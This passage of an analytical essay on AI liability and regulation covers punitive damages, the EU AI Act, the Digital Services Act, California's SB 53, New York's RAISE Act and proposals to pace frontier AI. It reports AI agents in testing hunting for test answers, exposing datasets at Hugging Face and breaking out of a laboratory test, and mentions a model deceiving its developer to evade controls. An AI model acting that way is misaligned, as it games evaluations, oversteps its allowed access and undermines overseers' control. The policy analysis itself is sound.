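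But if the company is worth only $3 billion, the same precaution saves its shareholders 1% of that, or $30 million, so skipping it is profitable. The largest AI developers are worth far more, so their incentives fail only for larger disasters, which matter most here.

Insurance doesn't solve this problem. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1957 American law that caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The cap is now about $16 billion, while Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation after the Fukushima accident would cost around $70 billion. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

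Gabriel Weil proposes a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a huge one, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose an escaped agent does $1 million of damage, and the same carelessness had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer would pay $1 million for the damage and another $100 million for the risk. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters too large for them to pay for.

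The result depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can check. If the chance was 1 in a million, the extra payment falls from $100 million to $1 million, and informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they would be a hundred times the compensation.

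Weil's remedy also requires a small accident to happen first. OpenAI had one at Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for test answers and five datasets were exposed. If a developer's first serious accident is the irreversible one, there will have been no earlier accident for which a court could award damages.

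## What do rules look like that need no individual victim?

An official can decide whether to permit a new chemical plant before anyone is harmed, whereas a court usually has to wait for an accident before it can award damages. In the EU, a company that wants to build such a plant beside a river must first describe the likely effects on water, air and wildlife. The public can read the description and comment, and the authority must consider the comments before it grants or refuses permission. These rules apply without anyone having to show that the plant will poison them personally.

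In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha borrows three mechanisms from environmental law, because pollution resembles the societal harms of AI. Its effects often appear years later, build up from many small contributions and harm each person too little to sue over. The first mechanism is public oversight, including impact assessments like the one for the plant. The second is public monitoring, such as the independent data that the European Environment Agency publishes. The third is a set of rights under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and may comment on planned projects. People can also challenge unlawful decisions in court. Countries may limit who can sue, but environmental organisations normally qualify.

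Under Smuha's proposal, a city that wanted software to help decide benefit claims would publish an assessment of the software's effects on claimants and on the rule of law, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. She admits that the rule of law can't be measured the way nitrates can, but suggests breaking it into parts. For the benefits software, these might include how often officials depart from its advice and how many decisions are overturned on appeal.

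Companies write their own environmental assessments and have an obvious incentive to make them optimistic, but the system still has force because the authority can refuse permission. By contrast, almost no AI developer needs permission to release a model.

### Bans that consent can't lift

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few practices, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and puts duties on developers of the most capable models. The EU amended it in July 2026. Its main rules draw on different frameworks:

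| Rule | Closest framework | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | contextual integrity | February 2025 |
| Ban on indiscriminate scraping of faces | structural | February 2025 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes without consent | consent | December 2026 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | structural | August 2025 |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | individual and group rights | December 2027 |
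| Right to an explanation | individual rights | August 2026 on paper |

Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. Under the list of banned practices on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such a score may not lead to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. For example, a library may suspend a member who never returns books, but a landlord may not reject her because of a score built on her library record. This part of the ban is close to Nissenbaum's theory. The ban also covers treatment out of proportion to the behaviour, even in the same setting. Both parts apply whether or not the member agreed.

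The ban on scraping faces comes closer to a structural rule, because it forbids building a tool that could find anyone, even if nobody has used it yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission's guidelines, like those of the European Data Protection Board, don't treat posting a photo online as consent. The ban has no exception for the police.

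The ban doesn't cover voice recordings or scraping without AI, and it doesn't seem to stop police from searching databases built before the ban. The *EU AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) also exempts all systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency that analysed bought location data, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, would probably fall outside the Act.

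The newest ban does depend on consent. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may use AI to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable adult without that person's explicit agreement. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, makers of software intended for such images are expected to provide a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

Smuha complained that the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act banned manipulative AI only where it caused somebody physical or psychological harm. The final version covers "significant harm" to a person or a group. A campaign that pushed two million voters slightly towards one candidate might still fall outside the ban, because it could damage the election without leaving any voter much worse off.

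The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, and countries were splitting the work among many bodies. Ireland planned to divide it among its central bank, workplace commission, media regulator and data protection authority. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could therefore be fined €350 million, but a banned practice that earned it €20 million would still be profitable on average if the chance of the full fine were below about 6%.

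### An assessment that outsiders can't comment on

The Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment comes closest to Smuha's first mechanism. It requires an organisation to state whom its high-risk system will affect, how the system could harm them and how people will oversee it. According to SpringLex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), the duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for certain purposes in credit and insurance. An insurer that screened callers for depression to set the price of their life insurance would have to carry out this assessment. Ordinary private employers wouldn't, so the ten employers who all reject the same applicants could continue without one.

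Even if all ten employers had to do an assessment, they would probably miss the problem. Each would look at its own use and find a 70% rejection rate, which is unremarkable. The harm becomes visible only when somebody puts the ten results together. Smuha made the same objection to the 2021 draft, which judged each system in isolation and ignored the effects of widespread use.

The organisation sends its findings to a regulator, and public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database, parts of which are closed to the public. The Act gives outsiders no right to comment before the system goes into use. In environmental law, residents use that right to point out what the company left out.

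The amendments also postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A government office that wants to delay the assessment therefore has a reason to buy early.

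### What is a systemic risk?

The Act's most ambitious part covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a risk that is specific to the most powerful models, can spread widely and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to things such as public health, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The last phrase puts Smuha's societal harm into law. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

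Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about AI into the law instead of resolving it, making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. A developer can't be sure which harms to "society" it must foresee. Regulators can stretch the definition if they want a dispute, or decide that a harm wasn't foreseeable if they want to avoid one.

The Act has one precise test, which presumes that a model has the required capabilities if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But Kierans and colleagues point out that it is mostly unclear when the Commission would designate a model on other grounds. The threshold is also a crude measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

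In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drawn up by independent experts, that answers part of the objection. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and, with some exceptions, let outside evaluators test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

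A vague law with a specific code seems a reasonable compromise, because experts can revise a code faster than legislators can amend a law. But the four risks the code names are those that could cause a sudden disaster. Though the code tells developers to consider other risks too, it doesn't require them to examine whether governments are becoming dependent on a few suppliers. The July amendments also confirm that signing a code of practice creates no legal presumption that a company has met its duties.

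Another gap in the Act is that it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their best systems internally for long periods, partly to build the next ones, with less and less human oversight. OpenAI's agents were undergoing tests when they attacked Hugging Face. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a laboratory test counts as one once the agents break out of it.

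Environmental law offers another tool for such risks in the precautionary principle, under which governments shouldn't postpone action against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) combines this principle with the human right to life and concludes that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. This argument would avoid the requirement of clear and convincing evidence in the Trail smelter case. But lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires, and a duty on states does little unless some forum can hold them to it.

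### Anyone may complain

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act gave citizens no right to complain, and Smuha thought it left too much to national authorities. The final Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the regulator. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* concludes that complainants don't seem to need standing or proof of damage. The lawyers and journalists in *Clapper* lost because they couldn't prove that anyone had listened to them. They could have complained under such a rule if it had covered national security.

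The right to complain doesn't include a right to an answer. Under the article reproduced in EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, authorities take complaints "into account" when they plan their supervision. The July amendments guarantee a reply to national authorities but not to private complainants. If a national authority asks the Commission's AI Office to investigate a company under the Office's supervision, the Office must reply within four months and give its reasons if it declines.

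The right to an explanation belongs to individuals. Someone who was refused a job or a loan partly because of a high-risk system can ask what role the system played. She first has to know that a system was used, and she may struggle to use the right before December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems start to apply.

The objection that citizens lose the power to enforce is therefore largely correct, with one exception. The Act adds itself to the laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court under an EU directive from 2020. These organisations can seek an order stopping an illegal practice without having to prove that any consumer lost anything. But they can sue only businesses, so this doesn't help against a police force.

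### What platforms wrote about themselves

The EU already has some experience with companies assessing their own effect on society. Since 2023 its Digital Services Act (DSA) has required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to examine "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and children. They must reduce these risks and pay an outside auditor to check their work. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

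The first assessments covered 19 services. The companies wrote them in 2023, but the public saw them only in late 2024. In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups found that the assessments focused much more on harmful posts by users than on the platforms' own design, such as the systems that choose what people see next. The groups also complained that the companies gave too little data for outsiders to check whether the safeguards worked.

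Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, shows what self-assessment can miss. The Commission sent people to shop there, and they found baby toys and small electronics that appeared to break EU rules. That evidence led the Commission to conclude provisionally, in July 2025, that Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of examining its own marketplace.

The law has also stopped a product early. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok hadn't first assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, and nobody had to prove that a particular child was addicted. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding promise not to bring them back.

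The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers. Those breaches are easier to prove than a bad risk assessment. Regulators may come to focus on the breaches they can prove, even when those matter less.

Citizens' groups sometimes act faster than regulators. In October 2025, weeks before a national election, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom used the Digital Services Act to win an Amsterdam court order against Meta. The order required Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed that doesn't profile them and keep that choice.

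Under the July amendments, the AI Office supervises AI built into the largest platforms, and officials start with the platform's DSA assessment. But they may use information they obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so a company that revealed something damaging about its chatbot in a DSA investigation could refuse.

### California and New York

U.S. states have gone further than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a demanding AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. The law took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

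SB 53 requires these companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It defines such a risk as one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Unlike the EU's Act, it expressly covers models that companies use only internally, and developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. It also protects employees who report dangers, which may matter more than the plans and summaries because outsiders rarely know what to ask.

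A company can break this law without injuring anyone, but its duty to report incidents still depends partly on injuries. Under the version the legislature passed, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack caused no death or bodily injury, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to report it under the first test.

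New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

Only the state can enforce the main duties in either law. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat offences. Even $3 million is only 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its revenue, or $300 million for the same company. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so their future depends partly on the federal government.

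Both laws target structural harm, since they address a danger to everyone, but they work mostly through disclosure. They require a company to have a safety plan but mostly let the company decide how good that plan should be.

### Two plans for slowing down

In November 2026 the heads of two leading developers asked for more than disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

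This rule most resembles the permit for the chemical plant, because a public body could say no before the danger exists. It also addresses the race between companies, since a law can make them all wait. Over four generations of models, the rule would give evaluators a total of 8 to 12 extra months.

Anthropic has tried a small version on itself. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and everyone else's work continue in the meantime. The estimate supports Amodei's view that one company can't do this alone. A purely American law could have a similar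 problem: if the best Chinese models are only some months behind, four long waits could use up the American lead unless China agreed to something similar.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

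The measure they suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing at random among four. A lower number means better predictions, and it is much easier to check than a claim about "society as a whole". But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stop improving its model's predictions and instead make it more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A perplexity limit would then change how companies train their models without limiting what the models can do.

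OpenAI's plan also depends heavily on who decides whether safeguards are adequate. If the companies judge one another, they all gain from being lenient, because a strict judge invites strictness in return. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can also break competition law, so the plan may need government approval anyway.

### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this in 2025, and the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For forty years, until 1978, the American board that regulated air travel didn't let a single new airline join the major national carriers.

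Rules can protect big companies even if nobody intends it. A $30 million yearly safety audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $30 billion, but 30% at one earning $100 million. The leading developers also employ many of the people who understand the tests, so a new regulator would probably have to hire from them and ask for their advice.

Still, the charge fits these proposals only partly. California's law spares small companies the main duties. Amodei's waiting period would apply to companies whose models are much stronger than their predecessors, including Anthropic, while a newcomer with a weaker model could keep working and have time to catch up. Companies also lobby to weaken rules. Brockman was a major backer of a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's law.

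Weak supervision may be the more dangerous kind of capture. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while formally complying with the rules. They present aviation, with its thorough documentation and outside checks, as a better model. But the American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that plane killed 346 people.

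Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) is to give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at its negotiations and the same power to prosecute. A company would then have to win over its critics as well as the officials. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 has a version of this. It lets private citizens sue polluters, and sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it fails to do something the law requires. California's and New York's AI laws give outside groups no such power, so these groups can only complain if the attorney general ignores a worthless safety plan.
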